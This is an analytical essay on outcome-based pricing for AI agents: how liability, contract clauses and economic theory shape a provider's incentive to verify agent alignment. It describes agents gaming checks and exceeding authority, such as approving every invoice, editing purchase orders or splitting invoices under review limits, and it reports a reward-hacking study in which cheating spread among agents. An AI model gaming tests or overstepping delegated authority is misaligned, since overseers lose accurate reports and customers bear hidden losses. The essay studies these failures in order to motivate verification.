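# Outcome-based contracts, liability for AI-delivered services, and the incentive to verify alignment

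## What changes when a provider sells finished work

Under an outcome-based contract, the buyer pays for a defined result rather than for access to software or hours of work. American lawyers have worked for contingency fees, a share of whatever they recover for the client, since the nineteenth century. Jia, in *Software’s Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents*, treats those fees as a precedent for the way some software companies now charge. Software companies sold boxed programs for a flat fee in the 1980s and 1990s. Subscriptions followed in the 2000s and metered cloud computing in the 2010s. Jia counts payment by result as the fourth model.

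AI agents have made it practical to sell much more work by the outcome. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a multi-step task by operating other software, often without a person approving each step. Because an agent can handle a complaint or a claim from beginning to end, a seller can charge for the finished work. Up to three companies are involved. The model provider supplies the general AI model, the provider builds an agent on it and sells the agent or its work, and the deployer buys the result and uses it with its own customers, staff or applicants.

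When the agent makes a mistake, one of these companies or somebody outside the chain bears the loss. Contracts partly determine who that is, and tort law determines the rest by letting injured people sue whoever caused the harm, even without a contract between them. A company that expects to pay for an agent's errors has a reason to look for them early, but it also has a reason to write its contracts so that somebody else pays, which may well be cheaper. Which of the two an arrangement encourages depends on who bears the loss, which errors are discovered, what testing the arrangement requires or rewards, and what it leaves untested.

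### One job under three contracts

Checking supplier invoices is a useful example because the work is dull and common, and mistakes are easy to make and expensive. A furniture maker might receive 10,000 invoices a month. Somebody has to compare each one with the delivery note and the purchase order, which records what the company ordered and at what price, and then approve it for payment or send it back with a question. A careless check can lead the company to pay for timber that never arrived, pay for the same timber twice or, worse, pay an invoice that looks genuine but carries a fraudster's bank account number.

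Suppose first that the furniture maker licenses invoice software and its own clerks use it. Vendors now usually host such software and sell it by subscription, an arrangement called software as a service. The vendor may give a warranty, a contractual promise about quality that entitles the buyer to a remedy if it is broken, but the promise is about the program. Google Cloud, for instance, warrants that its Premium Software programs will perform as documented for a year. If they do not, Google repairs or replaces them or refunds prepaid fees, and the customer has no other remedy for the breach.

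The vendor may also commit to a service level, a measurable standard with a stated consequence for missing it. For software the standard is availability, and 99.99% is a common figure according to Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), a law firm's comparison of software and outsourcing clauses. If a clerk approves a $40,000 payment to the fraudster, the furniture maker still bears the loss, because the program was running and worked as documented.

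Suppose instead that the furniture maker hands the whole job to an outsourcing firm, whose staff check the invoices for $20,000 a month. The outsourcing industry has long had settled terms for this arrangement, which is called a managed service. The firm warrants that its staff will perform in a professional and workmanlike manner, by the standards of the industry. It also commits to service levels for the invoices themselves, such as processing 99% correctly. If it falls short in any month, the furniture maker gets a service credit, which is a deduction from the bill.

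The firm often also gives an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, usually ones brought by outsiders. If one of its clerks leaks a supplier's confidential prices and the supplier sues the furniture maker, the outsourcing firm pays. A liability cap in the contract limits most of what the firm can owe, often to twelve months' fees, which here come to $240,000.

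Some work also exposes the provider to professional liability, or malpractice, which is liability for work that falls below the standard expected of a competent member of a profession. An invoice clerk doesn't belong to a profession in this sense, but an accountant who reviews the payments and gives an opinion on them does. A client can generally sue the accountant for negligence even if the contract doesn't promise accuracy.

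A provider could instead do the checking with AI agents and charge $2 for each invoice processed correctly. If every invoice in a month is processed correctly, the bill is still $20,000. But the furniture maker no longer pays for failed work, and the provider bears the cost of computing and any repeated attempts. Other clauses in the contract, not the price, determine whether the provider warrants its agents' work, indemnifies the furniture maker or limits its liability. The two sides can copy those clauses from the software licence or the managed service contract.

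They also have to agree on what "correctly" means, including whether an invoice counts as correct if the agent approved the right amount three weeks late or matched it to a purchase order that was itself wrong. Jia points out that courts may refuse to enforce a contract whose essential terms are too vague, and cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47% of enterprise buyers struggled to define measurable outcomes. Another 24% said that outcomes often depend on factors outside the AI vendor's control. Mistakes also count only if somebody notices them, so the provider still earns its $2 for a duplicate payment that nobody spots.

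### What AI companies promise now

Most companies that buy agents today buy them on terms close to those of a software licence. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at Faegre Drinker, describes vendors fitting agents into standard software agreements with little or no modification, so customers typically get commitments on availability but none on performance. This is an impression from legal practice, not a count of contracts, but the published terms of the large model providers are consistent with it.

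Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including whether a human should review them, before using or sharing them. Anthropic supplies its services "as is", with no promise of quality beyond those it expressly makes, and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of error. Its indemnity covers only claims that the customer's authorised use of the service or its outputs violates a third party's intellectual property. For everything else, Anthropic excludes consequential losses such as lost profits and caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent or could have foreseen the damage.

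OpenAI takes nearly the same position in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It does offer the traditional software warranty that its services will conform to their documentation in all material respects. The customer is solely responsible for using outputs and evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI again caps liability at twelve months' payments, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, holds a version dated January 2026 with the same cap and an intellectual-property indemnity.

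OpenAI has since written rules specifically for its agents, which it calls dots. Under its *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, customers are responsible for the actions the agents take on their behalf and the transactions they make. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task, including setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions.

Google's indemnities for generative AI follow the same pattern. Google Cloud covers third-party intellectual-property claims over both its training data and the generated output, and by April 2026 its list of covered services included its agent platform. Responsibility for what agents do has shifted toward the customer. ConductAtlas recorded an October 2026 change that extended customers' duty to indemnify Google to include breaches involving AI agents.

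Some smaller vendors promise less. IPsoft tells customers that its AI outputs are "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed" to be accurate, and it does not cover claims that the outputs infringe. The newest features tend to carry the least protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for services it labels beta, and Google Cloud limits its liability to at most $25,000 for products that are not yet generally available, with a few exceptions such as fraud.

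A reasonable case can be made for terms like these when the provider supplies only a general model. The provider does not know whether a customer will use the model to draft birthday greetings or to release payments, and it charges for both in the same way. It cannot see the purchase orders or decide what the agent is allowed to access. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, adds that businesses have accepted this structure from ordinary software vendors for decades. He spoke to Barry for *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, a survey of the large providers' terms.

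Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, whom Barry also interviewed, answers that the disclaimers assume an operator controls what the software produces, and that this assumption fails for agents. Barry finds the argument from unpredictability somewhat persuasive for a consumer chatbot, but much less so when a vendor sells the same model at a premium for consequential decisions. Barry also notes that courts have yet to test these terms against specific facts, and that no contract can waive liability for fraud or gross negligence. Khater thinks large buyers could already negotiate an accuracy warranty fitted to the use, a partial indemnity for high-stakes errors and a duty to disclose known problems. Big financial institutions have the bargaining power to seek such terms, but most are not trying.

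These terms most affect the company in the middle, because if it sells finished work on generous terms, it promises its customers protection that no supplier has promised it. Suppose the invoice provider pays ten cents per invoice for a general model, or $12,000 a year. If it has promised to reimburse the furniture maker for any wrong payment, and a fault in the model sends $40,000 to the fraudster, it can recover at most $12,000 from the model provider. Even that requires a breach by the model provider, which is hard to show when the model was supplied "as is". The company in the middle may also have to cover claims against the model provider. A company that builds on OpenAI's models, for example, must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to its application.

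### Clauses borrowed from outsourcing

Mayer Brown proposes to close part of this gap with the terms of the managed service contract. The contract would first describe the service as a set of tasks that the provider agrees to complete using agents, rather than as access to a platform. It would then define a delegation of authority, which lists what the provider may and may not do through its agents, and policy guardrails, which set out how the agents may operate and when one must stop and ask a human. For the furniture maker, the agent might have authority to approve any invoice that matches its purchase order, but not to edit purchase orders or a supplier's bank details. A guardrail might send every invoice above $5,000 to a manager.

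The provider then warrants that the people who build and monitor the agents will perform in a professional and workmanlike manner, and that the agents' work will meet the same standard as if people had done it. It may also warrant that the service will conform in all material respects to the delegated authority and guardrails as defined. Mayer Brown advises that providers will generally not warrant perfection, but that the more exactly a customer defines the limits, the more willing a provider may be to warrant that its agents will stay within them.

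For ordinary errors, Mayer Brown proposes an accuracy service level, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order. At 10,000 invoices a month, that permits 100 mistakes, and a $40,000 mistake counts the same as a $40 one. Mayer Brown expects some providers to insist that service credits be the customer's only remedy. The accuracy clause would then limit the provider's exposure as well as measure the work.

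Indemnities become broader under this approach. A customer would ask for cover against third-party claims if an agent, acting on its own, breaches its authority or guardrails, for example by discriminating in an automated hiring process. In return, the provider would get exceptions for harm caused by the customer's faulty data or misconfiguration, and for any action that the agent escalated and the customer's reviewer approved.

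That last exception seems fair, but it also gives the provider a reason to escalate more decisions than it needs to. Each time a busy clerk approves one, a possible loss moves back to the furniture maker, whether or not the clerk checked anything.

Finally, the provider would keep a human-readable log of every decision its agents make, and the customer could audit it. Software contracts usually give the audit right to the vendor instead, so that it can check whether the customer has exceeded its licence.

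Mayer Brown offers these terms only as suggestions for where negotiations might start. They rest on a principle that other lawyers share, that each risk should fall on the party that controls it. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* applies this principle by separating the production of AI work from its later use. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification and for appropriate testing, even if it used AI in place of staff. The customer is responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, for changes it makes afterwards, and for acting without a review it had agreed to perform. The vendor would therefore be liable for a security hole in code it delivers, but the customer would bear the risk if it modified the code without revalidating it.

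In the invoice job, then, the provider would pay for losses from a bad match, and the furniture maker for losses from an out-of-date purchase order. Morgan Lewis would leave ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with correcting or redoing the work as the first remedy, and would allow separate or higher caps for particular risks such as data protection. Redoing the work suits a report that nobody has used yet. It does little for a payment that has already left the bank, and much of what agents do is similarly hard to undo.

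It is also harder to tell who has control than the principle suggests. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), which deals with firms that build agents inside a customer's own systems, adopts the same rule and then lists things that no one party fully controls: poor data, unwritten process rules, and changes the model provider makes to its model. It therefore recommends requiring a provider that blames the customer for a missed target to give prompt notice, keep working on whatever the problem does not affect, and complete a root-cause analysis showing that the customer's failure was the cause. These requirements are useful, but they leave much of the investigation until after the harm, when each side is looking for evidence against the other.

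### A price for results and liability for damage

Most discussions of outcome pricing conflate the promise that the customer will not pay for bad work with the promise that the provider will pay for the damage it does. A provider can make the first promise and disclaim the second in the same document, and the amounts of money involved are very different. The table follows the $40,000 payment to the fraudster, assuming that the bank cannot recover it.

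| Terms | Provider loses | Furniture maker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Software licence, supplied as is | Nothing | $40,000 |
| Managed service, 99% accuracy met, service credits the only remedy | Nothing | $40,000 |
| $2 per correct invoice, liability for damage disclaimed | The $2 fee | $40,000 |
| $2 per correct invoice, with a warranty that agents stay within their authority and a $240,000 cap | The $2 fee and $40,000 | Nothing |

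The last row is based on the assumptions that the agent broke its limits and that a court would treat the payment as direct loss. If the real supplier, still unpaid, stops delivering and the factory stands idle for a week, the lost profit is a kind of consequential loss that vendors routinely exclude, so the furniture maker would bear it even under that row's terms. A provider can also accept liability for damage without outcome pricing, as an outsourcing firm does when it charges a flat monthly fee and offers strong warranties with no sole-remedy clause.

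Pegasystems, which sells software for automating business processes, charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as a dispute or a claim. Its finance chief, Ken Stillwell, told CIO Dive that a price based on completed work "cannot be disputed". The company absorbs the cost of the AI and manages the risk from computing prices partly by choosing cost-effective models for each task. But a completed claim can still be wrongly decided, and a fixed-fee provider saves money whenever it uses a cheaper model or skips a check, unless errors cost it something.

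Paul Fisher, chief information officer of Seton Hall University, told CIO Dive that paying the university's outsourced help desk only for satisfactory outcomes might save money and would encourage the vendor to get things right, but would make the negotiation more complicated.

Few buyers have made the change so far. Tom Coshow of the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive that 19% of services buyers use outcome-based pricing and that 13% of agreements on the sellers' side include it. Gartner projects that the share of technology services contracts with such pricing will stay under 25% through 2031. Coshow called the increase "more buzz than reality" and suggested that buyers ask why they are bothering with outcome pricing if the vendor is not taking on the risk. The pricing specialist Kyle Poyar, whom Jia quotes, expects many vendors to describe themselves as success-based while charging for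 the amount of work their software completes. Customer-service companies that charge per resolved conversation are the best-known exceptions, but even their pricing depends a good deal on who decides that a conversation is resolved.

### What there is to verify

The measured result can quickly diverge from the result the customer wanted. Suppose that 80 of the furniture maker's 10,000 invoices have problems. An agent that approves every invoice without checking any will be right 99.2% of the time, which meets the 99% service level and earns the provider $19,840 for the month.

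Other failures are even harder to spot in the records. An agent with write access to the purchasing system could edit a purchase order to match an invoice. It could split a $12,000 invoice into three of $4,000, each below the limit that requires a manager's review. It could change a supplier's bank details because someone requested it by email. Unless somebody checks more than the final match, all of these are recorded as invoices processed correctly.

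Alignment verification means testing and monitoring whether an agent does what its principals intend, within the limits they set, and not just whether it scores well on the measured result. The principals are the people whose instructions the agent should follow, here the provider and the furniture maker. For the invoice job, the provider or furniture maker could plant duplicates and altered bank accounts in a test batch before launch and score the agent on those alone. They would also give it an invoice it can match only by exceeding its authority, to see whether it stops and asks. After launch, someone would check every change the agent made to supplier records against its permissions, look for approvals that cluster just under the $5,000 limit, and recheck a random sample of approved invoices. Complaints are a poor substitute for that sample because overpaid suppliers seldom report the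 error.

Lawyers already recommend parts of this. Mayer Brown warns that a single successful test proves little because an agent's output varies from run to run. It suggests acceptance testing against an agreed set of examples, with thresholds for accuracy and speed. It separately lists "observability", which means monitoring, sampling and auditing to confirm that agents stay within their authority and an acceptable range of performance, with access to logs, decision traces and records of the tools each agent used. An agent that approved everything could pass the acceptance test if the examples contained as few bad invoices as the furniture maker's ordinary post. Observability would catch the edited purchase order if the contract makes somebody responsible for reading the logs.

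Reading them costs money, and so does any other checking the customer does. Faegre Drinker would count the customer's review time when working out whether an agent saves anything. If the furniture maker's clerks have to recheck all 10,000 invoices, the company gains very little from the agent. The provider can usually test more cheaply, because it knows the agent and can spread the cost over many customers. But a price of $2 per correct invoice rewards the provider only for invoices scored as correct. Of the clauses lawyers have proposed, the warranty that agents will stay within their authority comes closest to giving the provider a financial stake in the agent's other behavior, but it applies only up to the cap and only to breaches that somebody finds.

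## When bearing the loss makes testing worthwhile

A provider has to pay for testing now, and all it gets back is losses that never happen. If it cares only about profit, it will test an agent when

> cost of testing < number of tasks × fall in error rate × loss per error × share of errors detected × share of loss borne

The harm that testing prevents is the number of tasks multiplied by the fall in the error rate and the loss per error. How much of that harm the provider would have paid for depends on the share of errors that are detected and the share of the loss that the provider bears.

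Suppose a provider completes 100,000 tasks a year at $4 each. It gets 0.2% of them wrong, and each error costs the customer $1,000, so the 200 errors do $200,000 of harm a year. A $60,000 test programme would halve the errors, preventing $100,000 of harm. The programme is worth running, but whether the provider runs it depends on how much of the customers' losses it must pay.

| Provider owes | Errors detected | Provider saves by testing | Does it test? |
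|---|---|---|---|
| The full loss | All | $100,000 | Yes |
| A refund of the $4 fee | All | $400 | No |
| The full loss | Half | $50,000 | No |

If a provider charges only for successful work and disclaims liability for damage, its only incentive to test is the $400, which is 250 times too small. In this example, testing is worthwhile for the provider only if the share of errors detected multiplied by the share of each loss it bears exceeds 60%. Full liability is therefore not enough if half the errors go unnoticed, because the product is only 50%. A provider that pays 80% of each loss, with 70% of errors detected, won't test either, because the product is 56%.

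Paying $2,000 for each detected error would make up for the half that nobody finds, but compensation is normally limited to the customer's actual loss. The provider also has some control over how many errors customers find. If it is fully liable and they find half, it pays $100,000 a year. If clear logs helped them find the rest, it would pay $200,000. Liability can therefore give a provider a reason to keep its records hard to read as well as to test its agents.

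Reputation may supply part of the missing incentive to test. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) predicts that it will discipline AI agents that sell their work much as it disciplines people, because past results affect what clients will pay. In the refund example, each discovered error would have to cost the provider about $600 in future profit before testing paid for itself. A loss that large is plausible if a few large customers talk to each other. But reputation, like liability, works only when somebody discovers the errors.

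### Losses larger than the provider

Bearing the loss may not make testing worthwhile when the loss is rare and enormous. Suppose a provider has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, perhaps because its agents corrupt many customers' records at once. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. But if the provider is worth $20 million, it can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $100,000 a year to remove the risk entirely.

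Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it causes and so has no reason to worry about the part it cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a party that might cause a loss L and chooses a level of care x, where more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. The best level for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. It is also too willing to do dangerous work. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

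Whether a company tests also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if its care fell below a required standard. Suppose a $15,000 test would halve the chance of the $500 million loss. Under strict liability, the test would reduce the $20 million company's expected liability by only $10,000, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if a court would accept the test as sufficient care, it would remove the full $20,000 of expected liability, so the company runs it.

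Shavell found this advantage for negligence in a model where care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money, as testing does, so the choice of rule is less settled than the example suggests. Negligence also requires a court to know how much testing is enough. Under either rule, this company would spend at most $20,000 a year on a risk that costs others $500,000.

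A company that would bear only part of a loss also has less reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $500,000 a year, of which $480,000 would pay for losses the company would never have borne, so it may rationally decline. Compulsory insurance would make it pay for the risk it creates, and might lead it to turn down the job. But Shavell shows that cover improves care only when insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, full cover removes even the company's $20,000 incentive to test. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that requiring a minimum level of assets can also keep small companies out of work they ought to be doing.

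This predicts that small AI providers will test reasonably well for everyday errors but badly for disasters, and that too many of them will sell high-stakes services. A thinly funded provider can also offer an unlimited warranty cheaply, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Customers would therefore benefit from checking a provider's accounts as well as its warranty.

A liability cap limits what a rich company can lose, much as a lack of assets does for a poor one. With the $240,000 cap from the invoice example, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $500 million loss to that customer costs the service provider $240 a year in expected liability, whatever the provider is worth. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to others who have assets and can control the party causing the harm. The model provider is an obvious candidate, at least for faults in the model, but its standard terms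 currently exclude nearly all of that liability.

### Paying for the part that can be counted

Even a wealthy provider with full liability has to decide what its agents should spend their computing time on, and the price affects that decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The employer chooses pay rates α for the measured results in order to maximise

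> B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t is the worker's effort on each task, B is the benefit to the employer and C is the cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the pay of a worker with risk aversion r depend on measurements with error Σ. The worker chooses t to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t), where μ(t) is what the measurements show on average. This expression doesn't include B, so pay gives the worker no reason to do something that matters to the employer but doesn't affect the measurements.

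Higher pay for a measured task can make matters worse by drawing attention away from other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. They also mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. When the unmeasured part of a job matters enough, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even if good measures exist for everything else.

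In the invoice job, an agent can spend computing time on matching invoices or on confirming that a supplier really changed its bank account. Raising the price per correct match from $2 to $3 would reward more matching but not more confirming. The theory predicts that outcome pricing will work well where the measured result is nearly everything the customer wants, and badly where much of the value comes from what the agent doesn't do.

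The case for a fixed fee is weaker for a company than for an employee. The fixed-wage result depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus, as most teachers do. A provider on a fixed monthly fee has no similar tendency, and its profit rises when it does less work.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies apply better here. One is to give the measurable and unmeasurable parts of the work to different people. The furniture maker could pay one company per invoice and pay another a fixed fee to audit changes to supplier records. The other is to restrict what the worker can do, most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. If an agent cannot edit bank details, the furniture maker doesn't need incentives to stop it from changing them.

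### When the customer must take care too

Shavell's model assumes that victims cannot affect the risk, but customers of AI providers can, because they supply the records, write the instructions and decide what the agent may do. This creates two-sided moral hazard, in which each party takes less care when its effort is hidden and the other party bears the loss.

In this version of the earlier example, there are 200 errors at $1,000 each, and everyone notices all of them. The provider's $60,000 test programme would prevent 100 errors, saving $100,000. The customer could also spend $30,000 cleaning up its records, which would prevent another 50 and save $50,000. Both are worth doing. The provider will test if it bears more than 60% of each loss, because its share of the savings would then exceed the cost of testing. The customer will clean up its records if it bears more than 60%, for the same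 reason. The two shares add up to only 100%, so no fixed split gives both sides enough incentive to act.

The parties can solve this problem by dividing losses by cause. If the provider pays for errors that its agents make and the customer pays for errors that come from bad records, each saves more than it spends on preventing them. This gives an economic reason for the lawyers' rule that each risk should fall on the party that controls it. But when nobody can establish the cause, the parties have to return to a fixed split, which gives one of them too little reason to take care.

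If an AI provider's warranty covers every error, whatever the cause, customers will probably have less reason to maintain their data or limit what they delegate. A sensible provider would inspect customers' systems before offering such a warranty, or charge more to those it can't inspect.

### The hidden choice of a cheaper model

A provider can also save money by running a task on a cheaper model without telling the customer. The customer sees only the answer and the bill, and cannot tell whether a poor answer came from a cheaper model or from bad luck. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose payment by outcome as the remedy, because the usual alternatives give providers the wrong incentives. Charging per token, the small unit of text that models process, rewards long answers, as Zhang and colleagues also observe, and a flat subscription rewards answers that cost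 the provider little to produce.

As early evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say the changes were meant to save tokens and reduce delay. The episode shows how easily a provider can adjust effort, but it is weak evidence that anyone reduced it for profit.

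Paying for outcomes requires someone to judge them, which costs money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, studied when a more accurate evaluation is worth paying for. In their adaptive contracts, the buyer first sees a cheap, rough signal of quality, then uses a rule fixed in advance to decide whether to pay for a better one.

A buyer does better by inspecting than by paying on the rough signal when inspection is cheap and the signal is a poor guide to which model the provider used. Suppose a good model costs $1 to run and produces an answer worth $2, while a free model produces a worthless one. If the rough signal is the same for both, the buyer can get the provider to use the good model only by inspecting. If an inspection costs $1, the buyer pays $2 for the model and the inspection together and gains nothing. If it costs 40 cents,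 the buyer gains 60 cents.

For a more realistic case, Saig and colleagues used data on how three OpenAI models answered a standard set of 805 prompts. The rough signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was whether it beat a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that won. The buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it, partly because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the best one. These payments made the best model, GPT-4o, the most profitable choice for the provider. The contract left the buyer $1.00 better off per answer, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection.

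They also examined coding, using 500 reported software bugs and six models. The buyer ran two tests on each piece of work and could pay to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to inspect work that had passed both initial tests. As tests became more expensive, the best policy was to inspect work that had failed both, and eventually to inspect nothing. A customer with costly reviewers might therefore do best to look closely at only the few results that give the most evidence of which model the provider chose.

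The team used known success rates for each model to calculate how a profit-maximising provider would respond to these contracts, but no real provider faced them. Audit clauses also pose a problem in theory, because if the threat of inspection works, the provider uses the good model and the buyer then has little reason to pay for the inspection. A buyer that can't commit in advance to inspecting will do so only if it expects to recover the cost, for example by paying less for work that turns out to be poor.

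Paying per success can also lead a provider to use a model that succeeds less often, if the customer is free to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a customer who pays this way and stops after the first success. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that reaches a success most cheaply. In the paper's coding data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run. Each success from Opus therefore cost about 2.8 times as much, and the provider would choose Sonnet.

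The cheaper model is the efficient choice if its successes are genuine and its failed attempts do no harm. Using it becomes a problem when failures harm the customer, or when the measure of success misses something that the better model would have got right.

A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes fails for a different reason. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues propose an anytime contract, which pays a fixed sum at the end if the record of results is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. If the better model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, two successes and a failure would earn the payment, but one success and one failure would not. Over a long contract, the provider would need to succeed about 56% of the time.

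The required payment rises when the good model costs more or is harder to tell apart from the cheap one. An honest provider can get nothing through bad luck, and a customer who chooses when to leave can exploit this. A more lenient threshold protects the provider but requires a larger payment. The customer also needs enough bargaining power to insist on such a contract, and few have it.

Under both the adaptive and the anytime contracts, the provider's worst outcome is working for nothing. These contracts can make a better model worth using, but they give a provider that charges $4 little reason to prevent a $1,000 error.

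### Verification as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around the cost of verifying work. They argue that automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, while verifying the result still depends on experienced people. In their model, verification costs more when experts' wages are higher and when it takes longer to find out whether a result was right, and less when experts have more experience. Automation may also remove the junior work through which people gain that experience. AI agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and competition pushes companies to sell it anyway.

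Their model of a company's decision is close to the comparison at the start of this section. The company chooses a verification budget B to minimise

> C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))A

C(B) is the cost of verification, A is the amount of work the agents do, τ is the degree to which they do what people intend, s(B) is the share of work the company can verify, and ℓ is the part of the harm the company has to pay for. The best verification budget rises with liability and the amount of work. It falls when agents are better aligned, because their unchecked work does less damage. If ℓ is close to zero, the company buys as little verification as it can.

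Catalini and colleagues expect serious liability to change what companies sell. Once anyone can buy capable agents, they expect providers to compete on how much risk they can take on and to sell an "indemnified outcome". They call this model liability-as-a-service, and suggest charging a risk premium based on how hard each task is to verify. Providers will need enough capital to pay for failures. They will also need good records of past mistakes, such as rejected drafts and near misses, which make new work cheaper to check.

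This is a prediction, and most of the contracts described earlier are evidence against it. The paper only sketches this part of the argument and leaves the full mathematics for a later version. The reasoning it does give is sound: a provider that bears the loss, and knows its agents better than any customer does, should be able to reduce errors at lower cost.

However, the formula puts no limit on what a company can pay, so it misses the judgment-proof problem, although the paper does discuss the need for capital. It also takes ℓ as given, when in practice ℓ depends on somebody finding the harm and tracing it to the company. As the paper notes, work whose results take years to judge is the hardest to verify. For the same reason, companies are least likely to be held liable for harm caused by such work.

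A provider can also charge for accepting liability without verifying its work. The provider with 200 errors a year could add $2 to its $4 price, use the $200,000 to compensate customers and test nothing. It would make more money by testing if a $60,000 test programme saved it $100,000 in compensation. If the programme cost $120,000, it would pay the claims instead. That result is reasonable when money fully compensates the customer, but much worse when the harm is serious or falls on people outside the contract.

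The most important assumption is that verification depends on human time. Some checks are already mechanical and need little of it. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. For other work, they argue that having AI check AI only appears to remove the need for human time, because a checker that resembles the worker may share its blind spots. The company would then believe it had verified work that is still wrong.

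They are right that this can happen, but they assume in their model that shared errors are large and do not measure them. They also advise companies to use different families of models for verification, which implies that AI checkers can help if they are independent enough. A provider can measure how much a given checker misses by planting errors, as in the invoice test. One such measurement comes from experiments on cheating among agents, where the checker did surprisingly well.

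### Accepted work and honest work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and, if they could not complete the task, to stop and explain why. An agent could still cheat by having its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. This is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

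Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had not seen the sentence and had no earlier work to look at. An outcome-based contract contains similar information, since it defines the result that counts. The agents were not earning money, so the experiment doesn't test pricing directly, but it suggests that how a provider describes success to its agents can considerably affect how often they cheat.

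Seeing other agents' work had an even larger effect. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The "accepted" label contributed to this, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code before accepting it. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, the arrangement that Catalini and colleagues distrust most, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The shared blind spot did not appear when the rule was clear and the violation visible, but it might well appear where the rule is vaguer. Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

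Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Cheating also did not spread everywhere. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The results show how cheating can spread but give little evidence of how often it starts in commercial work.

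They do show why an accepted result is weak evidence of good conduct. On these problems an honest agent failed the check and a cheating agent passed, so a customer paying per accepted program would have paid almost entirely for cheats. Ordinary work contains fewer faulty checks, but they still favor the cheating agent. If 10 checks in 1,000 are wrong, an honest agent that makes no mistakes passes 990 and one that also games the faulty checks passes all 1,000, so a customer comparing them by results would choose the one that cheats.

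This also makes it harder to calculate when testing is worthwhile. A provider that tests one agent alone might measure a 7% cheating rate and then run teams in which most agents cheat. An undetected early error can also make later errors more likely, so the simple formula understates the value of catching errors quickly.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents cannot see. If a provider charges $4 for each of 100,000 tasks, hidden tests that reject 1% of the work that would otherwise be accepted would cost it $4,000 in fees, plus the cost of running them. A provider that owes nothing for bad work would therefore lose money by using these tests.

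## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

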